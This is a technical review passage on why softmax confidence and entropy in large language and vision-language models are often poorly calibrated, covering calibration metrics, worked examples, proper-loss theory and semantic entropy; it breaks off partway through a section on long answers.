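# Why softmax confidence and entropy are poorly calibrated in large language and vision-language models

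## Confidence scores, calibration and how each is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A vision-language model does the same for text that follows an image. Because these numbers are probabilities, people and programs often treat them as the chance that an answer is right. Under that interpretation, answers with probability 0.9 should be right nine times in ten, and a system could act on high-probability answers and pass low-probability ones to a person.

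Calibration is the agreement between a confidence score and how often the answers given that score are right. Meteorologists studied it in weather forecasts long before neural networks, and it became a standing concern in machine learning after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that large image classifiers were far more confident than accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reports that base language models, which are trained only to predict the next token of their pretraining text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It also reports that later training on instructions and human preferences (post-training) damages calibration even where it raises accuracy. A badly calibrated score may still rank right answers above wrong ones, and this ability is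 measured separately.

### From hidden state to probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds updates computed from the token's own vector and those of the tokens before it. The vector that the network holds for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set out the last steps. The model normalises the final hidden state h and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product is a list of real numbers, one per token, known as logits:

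z = W · norm(h)

A logit can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding ten to all three logits would not change the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities always sum to one, so even a prompt of random characters produces a valid distribution. To write an answer, the model selects one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities.

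In the most common kind of vision-language model, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and computes a vector for each patch. A second, small network maps these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors, and they are placed in the input sequence with the question. The language model then computes logits and a softmax over the vocabulary, as described above. If the question asks what colour a car is, a probability of 0.9 on "red" is the probability that the text continues with "red". It reflects how likely the car is to be red only to the extent that training has linked the two.

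Other models apply the softmax to a short list instead. CLIP, which matches images with text, computes one vector for the image and one for each candidate caption, and treats their scaled similarities as logits. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fed a single vector for a whole text into a small classifier with two to four labels. The length of the list affects how to read a score, because 0.5 is weak among two labels but quite strong among a hundred thousand tokens.

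### Scores computed from the output probabilities

The simplest score is softmax confidence, the probability of the chosen token, class or option. When the model chooses the most probable one, this is

confidence = maxₖ pₖ

Entropy takes in the whole distribution instead of its peak:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and highest when every outcome is equally likely. Two distributions with the same softmax confidence can differ widely in entropy. If one token has probability 0.6 and one other has 0.4, the entropy is about 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If forty other tokens share that 0.4 equally, it is about 2.15. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty, which describes the whole prediction for a given input, from confidence, which describes one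 particular answer. Both can be low when a model samples its output, because a sharply peaked distribution has low entropy but the sampled token may still be improbable.

For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, the sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on what came before:

p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so long answers score low for being long. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12. The usual remedy is to take the T-th root, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

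length-normalised probability = p(y | x)^(1/T)

Perplexity is the reciprocal of the length-normalised probability, p(y | x)^(−1/T), or equivalently the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Lower perplexity means higher confidence. In the example, both answers now score 0.9, with a perplexity of 1.11. However, averaging can hide a low-probability token. If nineteen tokens in a twenty-token sentence have probability 0.99 and one, the year of a battle, has 0.1, the length-normalised probability is still 0.88, even though the sentence's correctness depends only on the year.

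Some scores need a second prompt. One that Liang and colleagues list is P(True), for which the model reads a proposed answer and a question about whether it is correct. The score is the probability of the token "True". All of these are output-probability scores, because they use only the probabilities at the end of the network. There is rarely one obvious way to compute them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that even on plain multiple-choice questions, a researcher must decide which tokens represent an answer and how to account for its length, and that these decisions change the measured confidence.

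### Measures of calibration and discrimination

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration by the condition

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If a model is calibrated, eighty of every hundred answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration can only be checked over many answers, not from a single one. It also doesn't require high accuracy, since a model that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

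A reliability diagram shows how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal; points below it indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. Guo and colleagues drew these diagrams for two image classifiers on the same dataset, a five-layer network of an older design and a 110-layer network. The older network stayed near the diagonal. The deeper one made fewer errors, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. As they note, the diagram does not show how many answers fall in each bin, so a large gap may involve only a few answers.

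Expected calibration error (ECE) restores those numbers by weighting each bin by its size. With n answers in bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The best possible expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so an ECE of 0.1 may come from an overconfident model or an underconfident one.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p̂ᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

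Brier score = (1/n) Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) score on average by reporting the true probabilities. It depends on both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a single Brier score does not show which one caused a poor result.

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the formula as the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score. Ties conventionally count as half. A value of 1.0 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves it unchanged.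 A model could squeeze all its scores into the range from 0.98 to 0.99 while keeping their order, and its AUROC would stay the same even though the scores would be useless as probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 35 of them are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 25 of them are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 in the first group and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

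AUROC is computed by pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which gives 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 35 × 25 = 875 pairs. The two scores are equal in another 1,150 pairs, each of which counts as half, adding 575. The AUROC is therefore 1,450 / 2,400, or about 0.60.

Replacing every score with 0.6, the overall accuracy, lowers ECE to zero, because answers scored 0.6 are right 60% of the time. It also lowers AUROC to 0.5, because every pair is now a tie. The scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers. With the original scores, a user could raise accuracy from 60% to 70% by keeping only the upper group. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) flags this degenerate case as a reason to report both ECE and AUROC. Changing the original scores to the true accuracy of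 each group, from 0.9 to 0.7 and from 0.6 to 0.5, corrects the calibration and keeps the ranking.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The third version has the best Brier score, as it should. The constant score also has a better Brier score than the original, because its gain in calibration outweighs its loss of ranking. Someone who wanted to sort answers for review would still choose the original over the constant score. Some ranking measures also fail to penalize the constant score. Xiao and colleagues report the share of pairs in which a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, where lower is better. A constant score produces no such pairs, so it gets a perfect zero.

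Calibration and discrimination are thus separate properties, and evidence about one is not evidence about the other. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 81 of the 146 papers that test uncertainty scores against correctness report only ranking measures. Liang and colleagues also note that papers often present ranking results as calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

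### How ECE depends on its bins

In the worked example, every answer in a bin had the same score. Real scores vary continuously, so the choice of bins affects ECE. Suppose 50 answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and 50 at 0.6 are right 70% of the time. With separate bins, ECE is 0.1. With one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is zero because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged, and the reduction can be large. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) constructs a case in which two bins show almost no error while the unbinned error is 1/2.

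Finer bins do not solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer answers and its accuracy becomes a noisy estimate. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at 0.8 confidence, the number correct will rarely be exactly 40, and chance alone produces an average gap of between 0.04 and 0.05 between confidence and accuracy. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling, and the estimate comes out positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) observes. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) splits the total error of the estimate into a part due to binning and a part due to the finite sample. Binning lowers the estimate and the finite sample tends to raise it, so it is hard to tell whether a published figure is too high or too low.

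Ten bins of equal width are a common default, used by Xiao and colleagues, but they work poorly for overconfident models. When most scores lie above 0.9, the last bin holds nearly all the answers and the other nine contribute very little. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes this problem and one remedy, which is to use bins that hold equal numbers of answers and have lower bias.

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate a proof that no estimator of ECE, binned or otherwise, is accurate for every distribution of data. For the squared version of ECE and scores that vary continuously around 0.5, every estimator has some distribution on which its average is off by about 0.125 or more, however large the sample. Their substitute sorts the answers by score and, for each adjacent pair, multiplies the two differences between outcome and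 score. The products average zero under perfect calibration. Where the model is overconfident, both differences tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive. On average this measure never exceeds the true squared error, and it falls far below it only if miscalibration fluctuates erratically as the score rises. In practice, a drop in ECE from 0.30 to 0.05 on a few thousand answers is meaningful under any reasonable binning, but a difference between 0.04 and 0.05 in two papers with different bins probably is not.

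All these measures also rely on accurate labels of which answers are correct. That is safe for multiple choice but much less safe for free text, where a judge must decide whether a differently worded answer counts. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the same correctness classifiers on labels from word overlap, an automatic consistency score and a language model acting as judge. The choice of labels alone changed AUROC.

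### Other sources of a confidence score

Confidence scores can also come from sources other than output probabilities. A user can ask the model to write down its confidence ("I am 80% sure"), which is called stated or verbalised confidence. This requires no access to the network's internals, and according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense it is sometimes better calibrated than the raw probabilities in instruction-tuned models. Another method samples several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree. Semantic entropy, for example, is the entropy over groups of answers that share a meaning. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares stated confidence and agreement using AUROC because stated numbers are often on the wrong scale and agreement among a few samples can take only a few values. Feature-level signals come from hidden states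 or attention patterns, usually through a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from them whether the answer is correct. The same model can be well calibrated on one of these scores and badly calibrated on another, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless the score is specified.

### The kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show when a model's output probability can be read as its chance of being correct. Theorems about next-token training describe the properties a model must have if it minimises its training loss, but real models meet the theorems' assumptions only in part. Measurements on released language and vision-language models show how large the calibration error is in systems that people use, but they usually can't isolate its cause, because released models tend to differ in data, size and training all at once. Controlled comparisons change one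 stage of training and hold the rest fixed, so they can identify a cause, at least for the models and methods tested. Head-to-head tests compare output probabilities with probes trained on the model's internal features, using the same answers for both, and the results depend heavily on whether the test questions resemble the probe's training questions.

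## What next-token training guarantees about calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token in the training text. This procedure does not check whether an answer is true or whether confidence matches accuracy, but there is a good theoretical argument that it should produce calibration for some models on some questions. The argument is specific enough to show where it fails.

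### Cross-entropy and true frequencies

Take a group of questions on which a model gives its answer probability q, and suppose that the answer is right with frequency a. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the average loss is

L(q) = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the expected loss with respect to confidence q is (q − a) / (q(1 − q)), where a is the accuracy. The slope is negative when q is below a and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = a. A model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate has a loss of 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204, or about 0.696 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673, a small reduction of 0.023 nats that doesn't require the model to learn any new facts.

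A loss with this property is called a proper loss, and the Brier score is another example. Many reasonable-looking losses are not proper. Suppose the loss is 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one. At 60% accuracy the average loss is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is lowest at q = 1, so training on it would push the model to certainty on every answer that is right more than half the time.

Properness alone guarantees calibration only for a model that can output any probability for any input, and real models are more limited. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give a counterexample with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to two classes. The inputs of one class are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and those of the other between −1 and 3. Where the classes overlap, each is equally likely, so the true probability is 0.5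 from −1 to 1 and then jumps to 1. A smooth curve can't follow the jump, and the best-fitting one reaches about 0.8 just below an input of 1, where the true probability is still 0.5. Logistic regression could instead predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but that prediction has a higher loss, so minimising the loss produces a miscalibrated model.

### Local loss optimality

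Błasiok and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the requirement that the model have the lowest possible loss. They consider functions that change only the trained model's output, for example by turning every 0.7 into 0.6. If no such function lowers the expected loss, the model is locally loss-optimal. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when it meets this condition, for any loss that has the true probability as its only minimum. This holds because replacing 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the loss if the answers given at 0.7 are right 60% of the time, while any replacement raises the loss if they are right 70% of the time. The logistic curve fails the condition because reshaping its output would lower the loss, and logistic regression cannot do that reshaping itself.

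No trained network is exactly optimal, so they also prove an approximate version. It considers only gradual corrections and compares the most that such a correction could save with a smoothed relative of expected calibration error (ECE) that needs no bins. For cross-entropy the bound is

possible saving ≥ 2 × (calibration error)²

In the running example, the calibration error is 0.1, so the possible reduction in loss must be at least 0.02 nats, and it is 0.023. Because this minimum scales with the square of the error, an error of 0.02 may add as little as 0.0008 nats per answer to the loss, so the training signal to correct it may be very weak. The theory therefore supports expecting small calibration errors in a well-trained model, but gives little support for expecting none.

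Błasiok and colleagues argue that large networks should be close to locally loss-optimal, because a few extra layers can compute a gradual correction, and a network trained until the easy improvements ran out should have no such improvement left. They prove this for an idealised procedure that minimises loss plus a penalty on the network's complexity. For stochastic gradient descent, the method developers use in practice, they offer only a conjecture, which they call "informal and speculative".

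The loss in question is also the loss on new data, which helps explain why the image classifiers of Guo and colleagues were overconfident. Their developers fitted them to small datasets until they reproduced the training labels almost perfectly, but that does not ensure a low loss on new images. Language model pretraining uses so much text that the losses on training text and new text are nearly the same. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the loss has started to rise.

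*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the same reasoning to whole texts. Suppose we take every text to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale all probabilities so that they sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s equals the total probability the model gives to those texts minus the share of real text they make up. Unless this difference is zero, some small change in s lowers the loss. The guarantee is modest because it concerns a single threshold, while ECE covers every level of confidence.

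### From tokens to answers

The answer to a multiple-choice question is one token, so next-token calibration is what a user wants. A free-text answer has many tokens, but its loss is the sum of the token losses, so training on tokens also shapes the model's distribution over complete answers.

Nakkiran and colleagues sort every possible answer in that distribution into a class, using what they call a collapsing function. If the classes are meanings, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are in the same class. The model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most probable class. They estimate this by sampling 50 answers and counting how many fall into each class. A model is semantically calibrated if, for example, the most probable class is right 70% of the time among questions with a semantic confidence of 0.7.

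Suppose the model gives its top class a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every answer in that class by 0.643 and then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the class's probability from 0.7 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The wordings inside each class keep their relative probabilities, so the loss falls by the same 0.023 nats as in the case with two outcomes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top class exactly when no adjustment of this kind, with a factor that depends only on the confidence, lowers its loss. The proof uses the fact that the slope of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the outcome. If those differences average zero at every level of confidence, the model is calibrated and no such adjustment lowers its loss.

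The theorem holds for any way of sorting answers, including absurd ones such as sorting by third letter. It can't by itself identify the classes on which a real model will be calibrated. That depends on whether the model could make the adjustment, and this is less obvious than it is for a classifier, because a language model has no single output for "answers that mean Paris". It has to change the probabilities of individual tokens as it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the right change is to multiply each candidate token's probability by

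1 + (c − 1) × g

and rescale. Here c is the factor for the class (0.643 in the example), and g is the probability that the finished answer will fall in the top class if the model writes this token next. The token "Paris" has g near 1, so its probability is multiplied by about 0.643. "Rome" has g near 0 and keeps its weight. "The" could begin an answer of either kind; if its g is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.75.

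To make the correction, the model needs to predict which answer it will give and how reliably it will give it, starting before the first token and updating the prediction as it generates the answer. The predicted answer does not have to be correct.

### What is proved and what is assumed

The argument from pretraining to calibrated answers has parts of very different strength.

| Step | Support |
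|---|---|
| Calibration on answer classes is equivalent to local loss optimality | Full proof, with an approximate version |
| The correction is simple for a model that can forecast its own answer class | Proof that a small circuit can compute it, but no proof that training would find it |
| Pretraining removes every simple correction that would lower the loss | Assumption, with a related theorem about idealised training |
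| A base model is calibrated where it can predict its answer classes from the question alone | Conjecture, with experimental support |

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves the related theorem in the third row. Multicalibration means calibration within many groups of inputs at once, here every sizeable group that a network of k nodes can pick out. If the best network of size n is miscalibrated on such a group, a network about k nodes larger could correct the error and reach a noticeably lower loss. But the lowest achievable loss never rises with size and starts no higher than 1, so it can drop noticeably at only a limited number of sizes. At all other sizes, a network with close to the lowest loss for its size must be multicalibrated. For k = 100 and a calibration error of about 0.1, the theorem allows at most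 10,200 exceptional sizes.

The theorem concerns networks that already have nearly the lowest loss for their size. It doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, and the paper warns against reading it as a promise about trained networks. We therefore still have to assume that pretraining leaves no easy gains. This assumption is mild because it doesn't require the model to be close to the best possible.

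Researchers can test the conjecture in the last row without knowing any correct answers. Nakkiran and colleagues add a small adapter to a base model and train it to predict, from the question alone, the mix of answer classes that the model produces when sampled. According to the theory, the model should be calibrated where the adapter succeeds, and their experiments broadly support this.

### Where the guarantee stops

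Even under these assumptions, the theory covers only the probability of the most probable class. Calibrating the whole distribution would require more kinds of correction than a model could learn, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it in general. This matters for entropy, which also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other answers. A base model could be calibrated on its top answer and still have an entropy that is systematically too high or too low.

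The equivalence theorem also applies to only one distribution of questions and answers at a time, and strictly speaking that distribution has to be the training data. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on both history and chemistry questions, but gets 60% of the history questions and 80% of the chemistry questions right. With equal numbers of each, it is calibrated overall but miscalibrated on each subject. Training can fix this if the network can tell the subjects apart, which is easy here. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration on any dataset that the model can recognise and that resembles a fair-sized part of its pretraining text. They do not expect it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

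Cross-entropy fits a model to what people write, including their misconceptions. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses the shape of the Earth as an example. If one text in ten asserted that the Earth is flat, a model that matched its training data perfectly would do the same in one sample out of ten. Its probabilities would be calibrated to the training text but inaccurate about the Earth's shape.

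A calibrated model can still invent facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model calibrated in a sense suited to text generation must produce falsehoods at a certain rate about arbitrary facts, meaning those that it cannot determine from its training data. For example, a calibrated model with no information about an obscure person's birthday gives each date a probability of about 1/365, so whichever date it samples is almost certainly wrong. Its low confidence is accurate, but the sampled text shows only a definite date. The proof gives no statistical reason for pretraining to cause such errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data.

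Later training on a different objective removes the theoretical support for calibration, since the equivalence depends on a proper loss. Fine-tuning on example responses still uses cross-entropy, so the argument can carry over, with those responses as the new reference distribution. The argument does not cover training on rewards or human preferences. A model trained that way might still be calibrated, but there is no theoretical reason to expect it.

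Written-out reasoning violates another condition. When a model works through a hard maths problem, it usually can't predict its final answer until it has done most of the reasoning, so it can't compute g at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues note that this is what makes reasoning useful, because the extra computation leads to an answer the model could not have produced immediately. A base model may therefore be calibrated when it answers immediately and lose that calibration when it reasons first.

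Calibration also worsens as a model generates longer text. During pretraining, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates text, it continues from its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compares a model's entropy over its own generations with its loss on human text, which would be equal if the model matched the true distribution. Entropy per token rises as the generated text grows longer. This error accumulates at about the same rate in models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, so scale alone seems unlikely to fix it. Cao also proves that a tool for predicting a text's future entropy would make it possible to lower the entropy without raising the loss, and semantic calibration likewise depends on predicting what comes later.

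### Estimating text or giving a good answer

Wagner and Abend have a more basic objection to reading token probabilities as probabilities of events. They distinguish distribution estimation, which aims to match how often each output occurs, from response prediction, which aims to return one good output. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A good estimate of the distribution is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. The most accurate way to predict individual tosses is to call heads every time, which is right 60% of the time. Calling heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest is right only 52% of the time. A model that maximised accuracy would put a probability of 1 on heads and be right 60% of the time. It would be badly overconfident by the usual calibration measures, even though its objective did not require it to output 0.6.

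The wording of a prompt can switch a model from predicting text to answering a question about it. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often people continue that way. If the prompt quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, "are" should get a probability near 1, as long as it is the most common continuation. This applies to base models too, because the text after such a question is people's best answers to it.

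Wagner and Abend identify two situations in which the probability of a statement would match the probability of the event it describes. In one, the writer has seen the outcome and always reports it faithfully. In the other, the writer hasn't seen the outcome but has a correct estimate of its probability, and names outcomes at random in proportion to that estimate. A writer who wants to be right has little reason to do this. Writers also often fail to report faithfully what they have seen. For example, they rarely mention that a banana is yellow, and language models lean towards describing bananas as green.

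*Position: Express Your Doubts* concludes that people who measure overconfidence in instruction-tuned models are making a "category error", since the two distributions were never meant to agree. It proposes having the model state its confidence instead, an approach it calls second-order prediction, so that reporting 60% is itself the accurate response. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) calls this "the only theoretically sound method", a stronger wording than the preprint abstract's "a theoretically sound method".

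The argument against reading the token probabilities of post-trained models as beliefs is strong, and it agrees with the theory of proper losses. An objective that rewards only the chosen answer does nothing to keep a model's probabilities at the true frequencies. The charge of a category error is less convincing, because a user who needs to know the chance that an answer is right faces the same gap whatever it is called. Overconfidence is not good evidence for the framework, despite what Wagner and Abend suggest, because overfitting also produces it, even under a proper loss. The framework also has trouble explaining underconfidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models that reasoned through school maths problems. The objection concerns the scale of the probabilities, which may still rank right answers above wrong ones unless training drives them all to 1.

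The objection has less force for base models answering factual questions, because these questions, unlike a coin toss, have fixed answers. A perfect model of quiz text would give the correct capital of Australia a probability near 1. A real model spreads its probability because it cannot predict which answer the text will contain, and cross-entropy pushes that spread towards the model's success rate on similar questions. If the prompt looks like a quiz with an answer key, the writer of the key knew the answers, which is close to Wagner and Abend's own case of a faithfully reported outcome. Under those conditions, the probability of an answer class can serve as a degree of belief, and the claim that second-order prediction is the only sound method is too strong. The same reasoning does not apply to prompts that resemble forecasts. If every forecaster in the training text calls heads, a model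 that fits the text perfectly will give heads a probability of 1.

Second-order prediction also has problems, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge. Current models' written probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and listing a probability for every option quickly becomes impractical when the outputs are long. Wagner and Abend attribute such failures to the model's knowledge and reasoning and consider the objective sound. That defence holds only if training actually uses the objective. A model that has only imitated text will write "80%" where people tend to write it. Developers would have to score written probabilities against outcomes with a proper loss to give them the support that cross-entropy gives a base model's short answers.

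## What token probability and entropy measure in a written answer

A language model whose token probabilities match real text perfectly has learned how likely each string is. This probability differs from the chance that an answer is right because an answer can have many wordings and many tokens, a question can have several right answers, and some questions are about random events. None of these differences requires a fault in training, so they affect well-calibrated base models too.

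### One meaning in many wordings

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.4), "It's Paris" (0.3), "The capital is Paris" (0.2) or "Lyon" (0.1). The first three strings mean the same thing, so their combined probability is 0.9. The most probable string has only 0.4, which would wrongly suggest that the answer is more likely wrong than right. Similarly, entropy is 1.28 nats over the four strings but 0.33 nats over the two meanings. The other 0.95 nats is uncertainty about phrasing, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants the name of the city.

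*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) described this effect in multiple-choice tests that select the option with the highest string probability. "Computer" and "PC" can express the same answer, but if only "computer" is on the list, any probability the model assigns to "PC" does not count toward it. The paper's correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt for the same task, so that a phrase does not score higher just for being common. This can improve the ranking of the options, but the ratio is not a confidence score because it can exceed one.

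*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures surface-form competition by adding up the probability that goes to unlisted synonyms of the listed options:

competition = Σ over options [P(all wordings of the option) − P(the listed wording)]

If the options are "Paris" and "Lyon", the competition is (0.9 − 0.4) + (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.5. The paper also shows that competition cannot change the selected option when the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the unlisted strings total 0.5 and the gap is 0.3, so competition could change the selection. If the unlisted strings had been synonyms of "Lyon", that answer would have had a total probability of 0.6, but "Paris" would still have been selected because the string "Paris" has 0.4 and the string "Lyon" has 0.1.

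According to the paper's title, moving more probability onto the listed options does not always improve accuracy. Competition between wordings may therefore affect the confidence score more than the choice of answer. In the example, the model selects "Paris" either way, but with competition its score is 0.4 instead of 0.9. Rescaling the two listed options to sum to one raises it to 0.8, which is still too low because the unlisted wordings all meant "Paris".

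### Semantic entropy and repeated errors

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a more general remedy, semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that share a meaning, using a second model that checks whether one statement follows from another. Two answers go in the same group only if each follows from the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, but "a city in France" goes in a separate group. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. For the distribution above, the ideal result is 0.33 nats.

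Estimating this entropy takes much more computation than reading one token distribution. The model must generate, say, ten answers, and comparing every pair in both directions then takes 90 judgements, though comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group takes fewer. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate, because an answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from about 60% of such sets. The calibration theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only the probability of the largest group, not this entropy.

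Semantic entropy also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call such answers self-consistent errors. They compared each greedy answer with 15 sampled ones and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent as size increased, while other errors became much rarer.

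For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. If every sample repeats the error, semantic entropy is at or near its minimum, so a right answer can't have much lower entropy. The AUROC for token probability also fell, from 0.82 to 0.63, but stayed above chance because two answers that never vary across 16 samples can still differ in probability.

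The sampling settings probably put more errors in this class. Tan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities before rescaling them. If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, the answer's probability becomes 0.988. All fifteen samples then agree 83% of the time, compared with 21% at a temperature of 1. Some wrong answers that appear in every sample may therefore come from distributions that gave other answers a noticeable probability.

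*Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, a position paper, uses confident errors of this kind to argue that most current scores measure a model's agreement with itself instead of its correctness. That describes the scores fairly, but agreement is still evidence of correctness. Across the four models and two datasets that Tan and colleagues tested, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors don't necessarily ruin calibration either. If a model answers 100 questions unanimously and gets 97 right, a confidence near 1 is only slightly too high. AUROC does not depend on how common the errors are, so it doesn't show how often a unanimous answer is wrong.

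A second model can provide some of the missing evidence. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *Uncovering Confident Failures* uses such differences by adding a term for disagreement in meaning among a small group of similarly sized models. This term can help only where the models do not share the misconception, and it again multiplies the computation needed for sampling.

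### Long answers

A classifier produces one distribution over all the possible outcomes, whereas a model writing an answer produces a new distribution at every token. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why scores designed for classifiers do not apply directly to written answers. Multiplying the token probabilities penalises longer answers, and averaging them can hide one doubtful fact among many easily predicted tokens. Averaging also does not separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts.

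Suppose a perfectly calibrated model writes two hypothetical answers of 30 tokens each. In the first, it chooses ten times between equally likely wordings that do not affect the meaning, and it is certain of every other token. In the second, it is certain of every token except one, where two years are equally likely and only one is right.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability | Mean token entropy (nats) | Chance of being right |
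|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten free choices of wording | 0.001 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 1.0 |
| One doubtful year | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

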